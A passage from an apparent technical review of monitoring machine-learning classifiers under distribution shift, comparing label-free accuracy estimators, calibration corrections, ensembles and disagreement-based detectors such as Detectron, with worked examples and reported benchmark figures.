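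In Leong's benchmark, the original prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so an alarm could mean that the safety classifier was correctly recognising harmful prompts. Leong therefore describes the results as detecting a change in scores rather than a fall in accuracy.

Harmless variation in prompts can also cause alarms if the reference is too narrow. When Leong replaced the usual harmless prompts with a mixture that included creative writing, programming questions and longer conversations, the false alarm rate of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The remedy is to collect the reference from the traffic the classifier will receive, for long enough to include its ordinary variations.

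Very large batches make the alarm more likely to respond to irrelevant changes. With 100,000 inputs and a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is only 0.005, so a shift of half a percentage point in the share of low confidences can trigger the alarm. Sun and Lampert recommend keeping batches to a reasonable size, because operators want warnings only about relevant differences. An operator could also require a minimum gap, such as 0.05, regardless of batch size.

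Neither choice shows whether accuracy has fallen, and estimating the size of any fall requires further assumptions or some labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then labelling the inputs it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier gets many of these wrong, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs. The method could exaggerate the damage when only a small part of the data has changed, because it selects the most unusual inputs, but it uses scarce labels where a problem is most likely to show.

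## Experiments on estimating accuracy from confidence

An alarm can show that a classifier's confidences have changed, but not how many of its answers are now wrong. Several methods estimate the classifier's accuracy from the same confidences. To test such a method, researchers compute the estimate on new labeled data without using the labels, then compare it with the true accuracy. The average gap, in percentage points, is the estimation error.

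### Four estimators and one batch of emails

Suppose developers have 1,000 labelled emails for validation, and 1,000 unlabelled ones arrive later. To keep the arithmetic short, let the classifier use only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Right on validation emails | Validation emails | New emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 95% | 600 | 400 |
| 0.86 | 76% | 250 | 300 |
| 0.70 | 60% | 150 | 300 |

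The classifier is overconfident. Its average confidence on the validation emails is S = 90.8%, but its accuracy on them is A = 85.0%. On the new emails its average confidence is S′ = 86.0%. Four common estimators give four different answers:

| Estimator | Estimated accuracy on the new emails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | S′ | 86.0% |
| Difference of confidences | A − (S − S′) | 80.2% |
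| Average thresholded confidence | share of new emails with confidence above t | 70.0% |
| Calibrated average confidence | average of c(s) over the new emails | 78.8% |

Average confidence matches accuracy only if the classifier is calibrated on the new emails. The difference of confidences method subtracts the fall in average confidence, here 4.8 points, from the validation accuracy. Its estimate is exact if the classifier is still overconfident by 5.8 points, and closer than average confidence unless the overconfidence has shrunk by more than half. The original 2021 version also uses a regression to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. Fitting it requires labelled examples of shifted data.

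Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. They choose a threshold t so that the share of validation answers with confidence above t equals the validation accuracy. The share of new answers above t is then the estimated accuracy on the new data. In the example, 85% of the validation emails have a confidence above 0.70, which matches the validation accuracy, so t can be any value from 0.70 up to 0.86. Of the new emails, 70% lie above t, so the estimated accuracy is 70%.

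The calibrated average first replaces each confidence s with c(s), the accuracy that developers measured at that confidence level on the validation data. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, uses this estimator under the name "confidence-based performance estimation".

If the classifier is as accurate at each confidence level as before, its true accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.3 × 76% + 0.3 × 60% = 78.8%. The calibrated average is then exactly right, and the thresholded estimate is 8.8 points too low. If the new emails are also harder at every level, and accuracy falls to 90%, 65% and 50%, the true accuracy is 70.5%. The thresholded estimate is then 0.5 points too low, and the calibrated average is 8.3 points too high.

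The thresholded estimate is exact when there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. On the validation emails there are 90 of each. If each confidence level stays as reliable as before, the new emails include 92 wrong answers above the threshold and 180 right ones below it, so the estimated number of right answers is 88 too low. The method reacts strongly to falling confidence because every email that drops below the threshold counts as a whole error. This helps when accuracy falls by more than the old calibration implies.

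### Precision and recall

Accuracy is a poor measure for a fraud classifier, since one that called every payment genuine would nearly always be right. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends the calibrated average to other measures for two-class problems. The calibrated probabilities of fraud for the payments that the classifier flags add up to the expected number of frauds caught, and those for the remaining payments add up to the expected number missed.

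Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 1,000 payments, each with a fraud probability of 0.80, and gives the other 980 a probability of 0.01. We should expect 16 real frauds among the flagged payments and 9.8 among the rest. The estimated precision is 80%. The estimated recall, the share of frauds that the classifier flags, is 16/25.8 = 62%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, is 2 × 16/(2 × 16 + 4 + 9.8) = 70%. The estimated accuracy is 98.6%.

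Recall is much more sensitive to miscalibration than accuracy is. If 2% of the unflagged payments are fraudulent instead of 1%, the true accuracy is 97.6%, one point below the estimated accuracy, but the true recall is 45%, 17 points below the estimated recall.

### Identical inputs, different accuracy

All these estimators depend on an assumption about the shift, and no amount of unlabelled data can replace it. For example, a classifier might label an email "billing" if it contains the word "invoice" and "delivery" otherwise. If the two kinds of email are equally common, and the word appears in 90% of billing emails and 30% of delivery emails, the classifier is right 80% of the time.

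Later the share of emails containing the word rises from 60% to 84%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- Label shift: billing emails now make up 90% of the total, and each kind of email looks the same as before. Accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.
- Covariate shift: more emails contain the word, but its meaning hasn't changed. As before, 75% of emails with the word are about billing, and 87.5% of emails without it are about delivery. Accuracy is 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

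The operator sees the same inputs and outputs in both cases, but accuracy has risen by 8 points under label shift and fallen by 3 under covariate shift. Calibrated average confidence estimates accuracy at 77%, which is correct for covariate shift but 11 points too low for label shift.

Importance weighting, another common estimator, recomputes the validation accuracy after giving more weight to examples that have become more common. It can give either answer, 77% if we weight emails by whether they contain the word or 88% if we weight them by class.

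Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class. They add that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which isn't quite true. If the classes were equally common at first and the classifier's boundary lies exactly midway between the curves, both error rates stay at their old value. The objection to the estimators still holds, because an operator can't count on having that classifier.

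Garg and colleagues also prove a general result. Suppose we know the old distribution of inputs and labels perfectly, and also the new distribution of inputs. Then we can determine the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our assumptions allow only one q(y|x), the probability of each label given the input in the new data. For two classes, 0 and 1, the proof goes as follows.

1. If only one q(y|x) is possible, we can compute the chance of an error for each input and average it over the new inputs. This gives the accuracy.
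2. Otherwise, our assumptions also allow some q′(y|x) that differs from q(y|x) on inputs that do occur.
3. Consider a classifier that answers 0 wherever q(1|x) > q′(1|x) and 1 wherever q(1|x) < q′(1|x).
4. On each of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under q than under q′, and the difference is |q(1|x) − q′(1|x)|. Its overall error rate is therefore higher under q by the average of this difference, which is greater than zero.
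5. The old data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both, and at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Step 3 picks a classifier for which the differences between q and q′ do not cancel out. For some classifiers they might, and an estimate could then be right even though q is unknown. The operator could not tell that this had happened.

Assumptions weaker than pure covariate shift or pure label shift can also be enough to identify accuracy. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the labels and a few input features change, and shows that accuracy is then identifiable under reasonable conditions. However, identifiability doesn't guarantee good estimates from limited data. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) compared its own method with the 2022 method on linear classifiers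 with changes in a few features, and the 2022 method did badly, especially where accuracy had changed a lot.

### Concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Pure concept shift does not change the distribution of the classifier's outputs, so it does not change the distribution of any estimate g(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), where f is the classifier and g is any function. An alarm based on such an estimate therefore has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate. The same is true of an alarm based on anything else computed from the inputs, including the activity of the network's hidden layers.

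Real concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs, which may change the classifier's confidences. Solozobov cites work in which estimates stayed reliable while the relation between inputs and labels changed smoothly and gradually, but adds that they become unreliable when the change is abrupt. Unlabelled data can't confirm that the change is smooth, either.

Pure covariate shift, which most of the estimators need, may be rare in practice. Kivimäki and colleagues looked for real tabular data in which only the inputs had shifted. They found a recent benchmark of real shifts, but every data set in it also contained concept shift, so they tested their estimators on simulated data.

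### The image tests of 2022

Garg and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of these estimators. They trained neural networks on photographs, satellite images and product reviews, and estimated their accuracy on data with many kinds of shift. Some of the estimation errors, in percentage points, were:

| New data | Average confidence, raw | Average confidence, temperature-scaled | Difference of confidences, temperature-scaled | Thresholded confidence, temperature-scaled |
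|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet photographs with artificial damage | 24.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Unseen subgroups, 13 broad classes | 38.3 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 10.3 |
| Unseen subgroups, 17 classes of living things | 35.7 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |
| Unseen subgroups, 26 classes of objects | 41.7 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 |

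On the satellite images, temperature scaling cut the error of average confidence by more than half. Some error remained because temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence found on the old data, and these networks became more overconfident on the new data. The thresholded method was better in every row.

In the last three rows, the new photographs belonged to the same broad classes as the training data but to subgroups missing from it. A network might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then receive pictures of others. Even the thresholded method had an error of 10 to 20 points on these rows. Replacing the maximum probability with entropy lowered its error to between 7 and 18 points.

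Garg and colleagues also tested a version of the difference method that fits a regression to labelled examples of other shifts. In a separate comparison on the living things, the regression reduced the method's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while the thresholded method had an error of 10.2 points without any such examples. A relation between confidence and accuracy learned from blurred pictures of familiar breeds evidently doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar breeds.

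### Why later tests favoured the simple average

Kivimäki and colleagues reached nearly the opposite ranking in 2025. They trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on simulated data with easy and hard cases, then increased the share of hard ones. With calibrated confidences, batches of 500 and a straight true boundary between the classes, the mean error was 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for the difference of confidences and 4.9 for the thresholded method. With a circular boundary, the errors were 4.2, 4.3 and 12.6 points.

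The two studies conflict less than it seems. In the simulations, the error of average confidence correlated with the classifier's calibration error at 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circle. Most of those classifiers stayed well calibrated on the harder data, as in the first version of the email example. The networks in the 2022 tests did not stay well calibrated, which gives an advantage to a method that reacts strongly to falling confidence.

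The average for the circular boundary also obscures a large difference between classifiers. Logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, fell from 80% to 52% accuracy as the hard cases increased, and its calibrated average confidence missed the new accuracy by 27 points. For the five classifiers that could follow a curve, the estimate was never off by more than 1.5 points. Calibration had corrected logistic regression's confidence for the old mix of easy and hard cases, and the correction failed when the mix changed, as it did when customers moved from computers to phones.

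The thresholded method had a separate problem with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Its errors with calibrated confidences were mostly around 10 points, even without other problems. This classifier sets its confidence by a vote among a few similar training examples, so the confidences take only a few values, and often no threshold leaves the right share of answers above it. A developer can check for this in advance by counting the distinct confidences the classifier produces.

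### Recalibrating for the new inputs

If the shift is a covariate shift, there is a way to repair the calibration without new labels. Białek and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Train a second model to tell new inputs from old ones. For each old input x, it gives h(x), the probability that x is new.
2. Give each old labelled example the weight (n/m) · h(x)/(1 − h(x)), where n is the number of old inputs and m the number of new ones. Examples that resemble the new data get large weights.
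3. Fit the calibration map c on the old labelled examples, using these weights.
4. Average the calibrated confidences of the new inputs.

In the earlier example of emails from computers (90% right) and phones (70% right), the share from computers falls from 50% to 10%. Emails from computers therefore get a weight of 0.2, and emails from phones 1.8. The weighted accuracy at confidence 0.80 is 0.5 × 0.2 × 90% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 70% = 72%, which is the true accuracy after the change. This works only if the second model receives a feature that separates the two groups.

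Białek and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with tasks such as predicting whether a person's income is above a certain level. They trained classifiers on data from 2015, calibrated them on data from 2016, and estimated their performance in 2017 and 2018. This gave 959 combinations of data set and classifier, and 36,557 batches of 2,000 people. The table gives the average error in standard errors, meaning the ordinary random variation of a batch's result:

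| Estimator | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 2.56 |
| Calibrated average confidence | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Calibration weighted for the new inputs | 0.97 | 0.90 |

For a classifier with an accuracy of 80%, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. Weighted calibration therefore improved on the plain calibrated average by a mean of only about 0.1 percentage points, though by more when performance had changed a lot. Random variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8 standard errors, so there was little room for further improvement. When performance had changed only slightly, assuming no change was accurate enough. Three of the four researchers work for the company that makes NannyML, but they compared many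 methods on a large public data set.

The weights are undefined for new inputs unlike anything in the old data, and they are hard to estimate for images, which have thousands of pixel values. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) uses a cruder method for such cases. It measures how far each new input is from the training examples in the network's internal features, counts every distant input as an error, and applies a confidence estimator to the rest. This keeps high confidence on unfamiliar inputs from inflating the accuracy estimate, but the estimate will be too low if the classifier gets many of those inputs right.

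### The spread of predicted classes

A classifier can fail by assigning nearly every input to the same class with high confidence. Average confidence does not reveal this failure, so Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, combine confidence with the spread of predictions over the classes.

Their best measure is the nuclear norm. They put the predictive distributions of all n inputs into a table with one row per input and one column per class, add up the table's singular values, and divide by the largest sum possible. The singular values measure how strongly the table varies along its independent directions. With three classes and many inputs, the extreme cases are:

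| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, and spread equally over the three classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Certain, and all for the same class | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One third for each class on every input | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Deng and colleagues computed the nuclear norm score for many altered versions of four image collections and measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between the score and true accuracy. On average, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 89.1% for thresholded confidence and 86.3% for average confidence. For one network that identifies bird species, average confidence explained only 53%, while the nuclear norm explained 99%. Thresholded confidence did slightly better than the nuclear norm on images with realistic three-dimensional effects such as fog.

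These figures measure how much of the variation in accuracy the score explains, not how far its estimates are from the true accuracy. A score that always equalled half the accuracy would explain 100% of the variation, but using it directly as an estimate would understate accuracy by half. To convert the nuclear norm into an accuracy, developers must first fit the line on shifted data with known labels. Deng and colleagues fitted it on artificially damaged images, and their natural test sets also fell close to the line.

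The nuclear norm is also higher when the classifier's answers are spread evenly across classes, which is misleading when the true classes are uneven. If 95% of emails are about billing because of a billing problem, a good classifier should answer "billing" nearly every time. When Deng and colleagues made the classes in their test images very unequal, the nuclear norm became less reliable, while average confidence still tracked accuracy.

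Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, estimate error rates with a method that depends explicitly on class frequencies. Their detectors decide whether an echo comes from a target or from clutter such as waves. They match each echo to a label so that the labels have the same class frequencies as the training data. They choose the matching that minimizes the average of 1 − p, where p is the probability the detector assigned to the matched label. This minimum average is the estimated error rate.

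Suppose the detector gives each of 100 echoes a 0.9 probability of being clutter, and half of the training echoes were targets. Average confidence implies an error rate of 10%. The matching must label 50 of the echoes as targets, with a mismatch of 0.9 each, and the other 50 as clutter, with a mismatch of 0.1 each. These average to an estimated error rate of 50%. The true error rate is 50% if half the echoes are targets, but 10% if targets have become rare and only 10 of the echoes are targets.

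This estimate of the error rate is never lower than the one from average confidence, because average confidence in effect gives every echo its most probable label. Zang and colleagues report that this estimate was more accurate than the usual ones on measured radar data under several degrees of shift. On the census data, however, a closely related method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.10 standard errors, which was worse than assuming no change. Class frequencies that varied between batches could explain this, but Białek and colleagues didn't test that.

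### Class imbalance and separate corrections

Class imbalance also causes problems for calibration itself. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier predicts "harmless" 900 times, with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 92%. It predicts "cancer" 100 times, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 75%. Overall, its average confidence is 93.3% and its accuracy is 90.3%.

Subtracting 3 points from every confidence makes the average confidence match the overall accuracy. But "harmless" answers are still overconfident by 2 points, and "cancer" answers are now underconfident by 18 points instead of 15. If a specialist clinic then uses the classifier and half of its answers are "cancer", the estimated accuracy is (94% + 57%)/2 = 75.5%. If each kind of answer is as reliable as before, the true accuracy is 83.5%. Separate corrections of −5 points for "harmless" and +15 for "cancer"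 would give the correct estimate.

Li and colleagues fit a separate difference or threshold for each predicted class, in addition to the separate temperatures already described. They then average the results of three estimators, which may use different scores. These scores include the maximum probability, the entropy, and an "energy" score. The energy score is computed from the raw scores before softmax, so it keeps their overall level, which softmax discards.

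They tested the system, called MOVAL, on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. The tasks included photographs with very unequal classes, skin lesions from seven outside collections, and medical scans in which the network labels every pixel. For the three tasks that classify whole images, the estimation errors were:

| Quantity estimated | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
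| F1 score | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Recall | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

On the skin lesions alone, the error in estimated accuracy was 20.8 points with raw average confidence, 11.0 after temperature scaling and 3.9 with MOVAL. MOVAL's advantage may come partly from the researchers choosing a different combination of estimators for each task and quantity. An operator with a new task would have to choose without test results.

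The errors for the other quantities are too large for most practical purposes. A hospital can't do much with an estimated precision of 60% if such estimates are off by 24 points on average. Precision is hard to estimate because it depends only on the positive predictions, and a rare class has few of them. On a test set containing only the two rarest classes of photographs, separate corrections lowered the error for accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large to be useful. The errors were smaller for the medical scans, where MOVAL estimated the F1 score to within 3.4 points on two-dimensional images and 7.7 points on three-dimensional ones.

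Separate corrections also need enough validation examples of every class. Li and colleagues recommend about 60 per class, and suggest that rare classes with fewer examples share a correction. They designed the system for changes of scanner, clinic or imaging procedure, and advise against relying on it when the patient population or the meaning of the labels has changed. If the different scores give very different estimates, they take this as a sign of a more serious shift and recommend a manual review.

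They also recommend labelling a small sample of the new data whenever the old calibration may no longer hold. With 200 randomly chosen answers and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy would be off by about 2.3 points on average. This is less than MOVAL's error of 3.1 points, and labelling a sample requires no assumption about the kind of shift.

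## Experiments comparing variance and disagreement with a single confidence number

Running several classifiers instead of one is worth the extra computation only if their disagreement reveals errors or changes that a single maximum predicted probability misses. Researchers have compared the two signals on three tasks: catching single errors, recognising inputs unlike the training data, and detecting a harmful change in a batch. The results differ by task. Ensembles often help, but mostly because averaging the models' predictions gives a better confidence number, while the spread between the models adds less.

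### Confidence under growing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five strengths, and compared temperature scaling, dropout, an ensemble of ten networks and several Bayesian methods against an ordinary network.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling kept the expected calibration error low for slight distortions but not for strong ones, where ensembles had the lowest error. A single network with twice as many filters was no better under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. Five members gave most of the improvement, although adding more, up to 50, still helped.

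The calibration error here compares accuracy with the maximum predicted probability of the ensemble's averaged output. The experiment therefore shows that averaging produces a better-calibrated maximum probability. It doesn't test whether an alarm based on predictive variance would work better than one based on that probability.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers on rotated and shifted handwritten digits. One Bayesian method, which gives every weight in the network a probability distribution, was the least accurate on ordinary digits but gave by far the best probabilities when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. Choosing a classifier by its accuracy on ordinary digits would have ruled this method out.

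In a similar test, reported in *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) rotated digits in steps of five degrees, up to 90 degrees. The classifier's performance fell by over 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%.

They compared confidence with a measure of disagreement. They ran the network n = 20 times with dropout switched on and counted the votes for each class. With h₁, h₂, … as the vote counts of the classes that received at least one vote, and h as the largest count, the uncertainty is

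u = 1 − exp(h/n) / [exp(h₁/n) + exp(h₂/n) + …].

If all 20 runs predict the same class, u is 0. If one run differs, u rises to 0.29, and if the runs split evenly between two classes, it rises to 0.50, so u is very sensitive to the first disagreement. Its rank correlation with the classifier's error was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlation for confidence was 0.84.

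A correlation of about 0.84 is still strong. Confidence mostly moved in the right direction as the digits were rotated, and a drop in confidence from, for example, 0.98 to 0.84 would set off most batch alarms. But it would be a mistake to read that confidence of 0.84 as an estimate of accuracy.

Vogt and colleagues then tried the dropout measure on road scenes, where a network labels every pixel. For a network trained on daytime scenes, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.68 by day and 0.77 at night. For one trained in clear weather, it was 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. These correlations show that the measure is informative, but the researchers report no matching figures for confidence, so we can't tell whether it is more informative than confidence.

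Another experiment tried to save computation by running the network once per video frame and comparing the answers from neighbouring frames. At 30 frames per second, this raised the measured uncertainty from 0.022 to 0.033. At lower frame rates it reached 0.058, because the scene itself changes between frames. A threshold chosen at one frame rate would therefore be wrong at another.

### Catching single errors

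Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, compared eleven signals for rejecting single answers. They used digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and European traffic signs, both clean and corrupted, and ranked the signals from 1 (best) to 11. The average ranks were:

| Signal | One network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability (averaged over runs or members) | 5.14 | 6.36 | 6.17 |
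| Margin | 5.22 | | |
| Entropy | 6.19 | 6.39 | 6.58 |
| Mutual information | | 6.42 | 7.81 |
| Share of dissenting votes | | 5.78 | 3.94 |

No signal was best in every test. Weiss and Tonella recommend ensembles where there is enough computing power, and the maximum probability of a single network otherwise. The maximum probability ranked above every dropout signal, although dropout has more theory behind it. Mutual information, which isolates the disagreement between members, ranked last, and did so again in a separate comparison, without ensembles, on eight ready-made ImageNet networks.

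The ranking depends on how one scores a monitor. Weiss and Tonella use the harmonic mean of two quantities: the share of answers the monitor accepts, and the accuracy of the accepted answers. On corrupted digits, with thresholds that aimed for 10% false alarms on clean ones, three of the signals gave these results:

| Signal | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
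| Maximum probability, one network | 48% | 96% | 0.64 |
| Dissenting votes, ensemble | 65% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Mutual information, ensemble | 42% | 98% | 0.59 |

Dissenting votes have the best score, but 9% of the answers they let through are wrong, compared with 2% for mutual information. A hospital might well prefer mutual information, even though it has the worst score. With 20 members, the number of dissenting votes can take only about 20 different values, so it is hard to set a threshold that gives a chosen false alarm rate. Some of the lead for dissenting votes may come from a laxer threshold. For the other signals, about 20 runs or members were enough.

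Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, criticize such comparisons more broadly because the four research fields that study detecting classifier failures each use their own measures and baselines. They also consider it unrealistic to test only on inputs from new classes, since classifiers also fail on altered inputs whose correct label hasn't changed.

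Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, cite that work among careful evaluations in which elaborate methods rarely beat simple confidence at catching errors. They reach the same conclusion in their own experiments on a different kind of disagreement. They compare a single classifier's answers on six slightly altered copies of each picture: rotated by two degrees, brightened, blurred, given more contrast, given faint noise, or compressed as a JPEG file.

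Their consistency score is the average of two numbers. One is the share of copies that keep the original answer, and the other is 1 minus the average change in the maximum predicted probability. If five of six copies keep the answer and the probability changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94)/2 = 0.89. The AUROC for finding errors on unaltered test pictures was:

| Classifiers | Maximum probability | Consistency score | Share of unchanged answers |
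|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, last layer retrained | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Vision transformers, last layer retrained | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen networks of mixed design | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |

The consistency score was worse in every row, and computing it took 8 to 15 times as long. The reason lies in the raw scores. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 3, 1 and 0, so the winner leads by 2. An altered copy can change the answer only if another class catches up, which means that the winner's fall and the other class's rise must add up to at least 2. If d is the length of the whole change in scores (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), this requires

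lead ≤ √2 · d.

Here d must be at least 1.41, for example when the winner falls by 1 and the runner-up rises by 1.

The original output already contains the lead, so consistency can add information only if wrong answers move further than right ones with the same lead. Kalita and Singh grouped pictures by lead and found that the size of the movement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. Most of the answers that changed had a small lead, and a confidence threshold would have flagged those anyway.

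The same inequality gives a rule for finding stable answers. For each picture in an unlabelled set, the operator takes the largest value of √2 · d among its altered copies, then finds the level that only 5% of pictures exceed. The operator can then count any new picture with a lead above this level as stable, without computing its altered copies. In the tests, 23% of pictures qualified, and the classifiers were right on 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The rule is in effect a confidence threshold that an operator can set without labels, but it isn't much use after a shift, because fewer than 1% of corrupted pictures qualified.

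Averaging the confidence over altered copies of a picture worked better than measuring the disagreement between them. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the original picture. Small ensembles whose members shared all but the last layer barely improved on a single network. Their averaged maximum probability scored 0.854, compared with 0.851 for one network. Kalita and Singh note that the members of such ensembles are less diverse than separately trained networks.

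For detecting single errors on ordinary inputs, few methods that use as little computation do better than the maximum predicted probability, though an average over several predictions can be slightly better. A stable answer can also be wrong. Drusen (deposits under the retina) made up 8% of the training examples for one set of retinal-scan classifiers but a quarter of the test examples. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Correcting the probabilities for the new class frequencies raised the share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over the classifiers tested. Like any correction for label shift, this one requires the whole predictive distribution.

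### When the confidence is itself corrupted

Consistency was more useful where the original confidence was badly misleading. On CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial noise, Kalita and Singh found that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. The consistency score detected errors on these pictures better than the lead in raw scores did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. A blurred copy was especially informative, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

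This gain is difficult to use in practice because it depends on having labelled examples of the same noise, and an operator who has those already knows about the problem. A model that combined confidence and consistency improved the AUROC by 0.13 when the researchers fitted it on such examples, but by only 0.002 when they fitted it on other kinds of corruption, such as blur and weather effects.

Deliberate attacks are the other exception. An attacker can change each pixel slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. When used to tell attacked pictures from clean ones, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 under the weakest attack and 0.73 under the strongest, compared with 0.37 and 0.02 for the maximum probability.

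The AUROC of 0.02 means that attacked pictures nearly always had higher confidence than clean ones. An alarm for unusually high confidence would therefore have had an AUROC of 0.98 under the strongest attack, well above that of the consistency score. Under the weakest attack it would have reached only 0.63, below the consistency score. The best signal overall was how far the network's internal features moved when the researchers altered the picture, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94.

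An attacker who knows about the consistency check can aim for answers that stay stable. A medium-strength attack of this kind lowered the consistency score's AUROC to 0.09. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the classifier's answer, compared with 98% of attacks that ignored the check. Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger versions, which might both change the answer and evade the check.

### Inputs unlike the training data

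No signal was consistently best for inputs from outside the classifier's classes. Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on letters, and most methods produced confident predictions. When they tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on house numbers, temperature scaling produced higher entropy than any other method, including ensembles. High entropy on unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to detect them, however, because entropy may also be high on familiar inputs.

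Kalita and Singh measured the separation directly, using networks trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers are very different from the training pictures, while CIFAR-100 photographs are similar but show other classes. The Mahalanobis score in the table measures how far the network's internal features for an input are from those for the training examples.

| Signal | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
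|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency over six copies | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency over the noisy copy alone | 0.910 | 0.846 |

Consistency under faint noise performed best on house numbers in 39 of 42 runs, but the researchers hadn't predicted this, and the advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100. The maximum probability did well in both columns. It may do worse on other kinds of data, since softmax entropy missed most of the changed inputs in the Wi-Fi experiments of Cotti and colleagues. An operator would have to test these measures on the kind of unfamiliar inputs they expect.

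### Detectron: training classifiers to disagree

A batch monitor should respond to harmful changes and ignore harmless ones. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to distinguish the two by actively looking for disagreement between classifiers. Their method, Detectron, is based on the idea that training data determine the right answer for some inputs but not for others. If a second classifier can match the first on all the training data and still contradict it on the new inputs, the training data gave little support for the first classifier's answers on those inputs.

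The procedure for a batch of new inputs is:

1. Record the deployed classifier's answers for the batch.
2. Train a new classifier of the same type to be right on the original training data and to give any other answer on the batch.
3. Train further classifiers in the same way, each on the inputs where none has yet managed to disagree.
4. Compute the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagrees.
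5. Raise an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with batches of familiar inputs that went through the same procedure.

For step 2, the training penalty on a new input is the average of −ln p over all classes except the deployed classifier's answer, where p is the new classifier's probability for each class. Suppose the deployed classifier's answer is "billing" and there are two other classes. With "billing" listed first, the penalty is 2.30 for a prediction of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and 0.92 for (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Its lowest possible value is 0.69, for (0, 0.5, 0.5). The penalty therefore trains the new classifier to move probability away from "billing" without favouring either of the other classes.

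Correct answers on the training data must take priority over disagreement on the new inputs, so Ginsberg and colleagues give each of the m new inputs a weight of 1/(m + 1). With 50 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than one extra correct answer on the training data.

*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) describes a test on CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 photographs that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Classifiers tend to do slightly worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. Ginsberg trained ensembles of five to disagree on 50 familiar photographs, and repeated this 100 times to set a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate. Detectron then flagged 83% of the batches of 50 new photographs.

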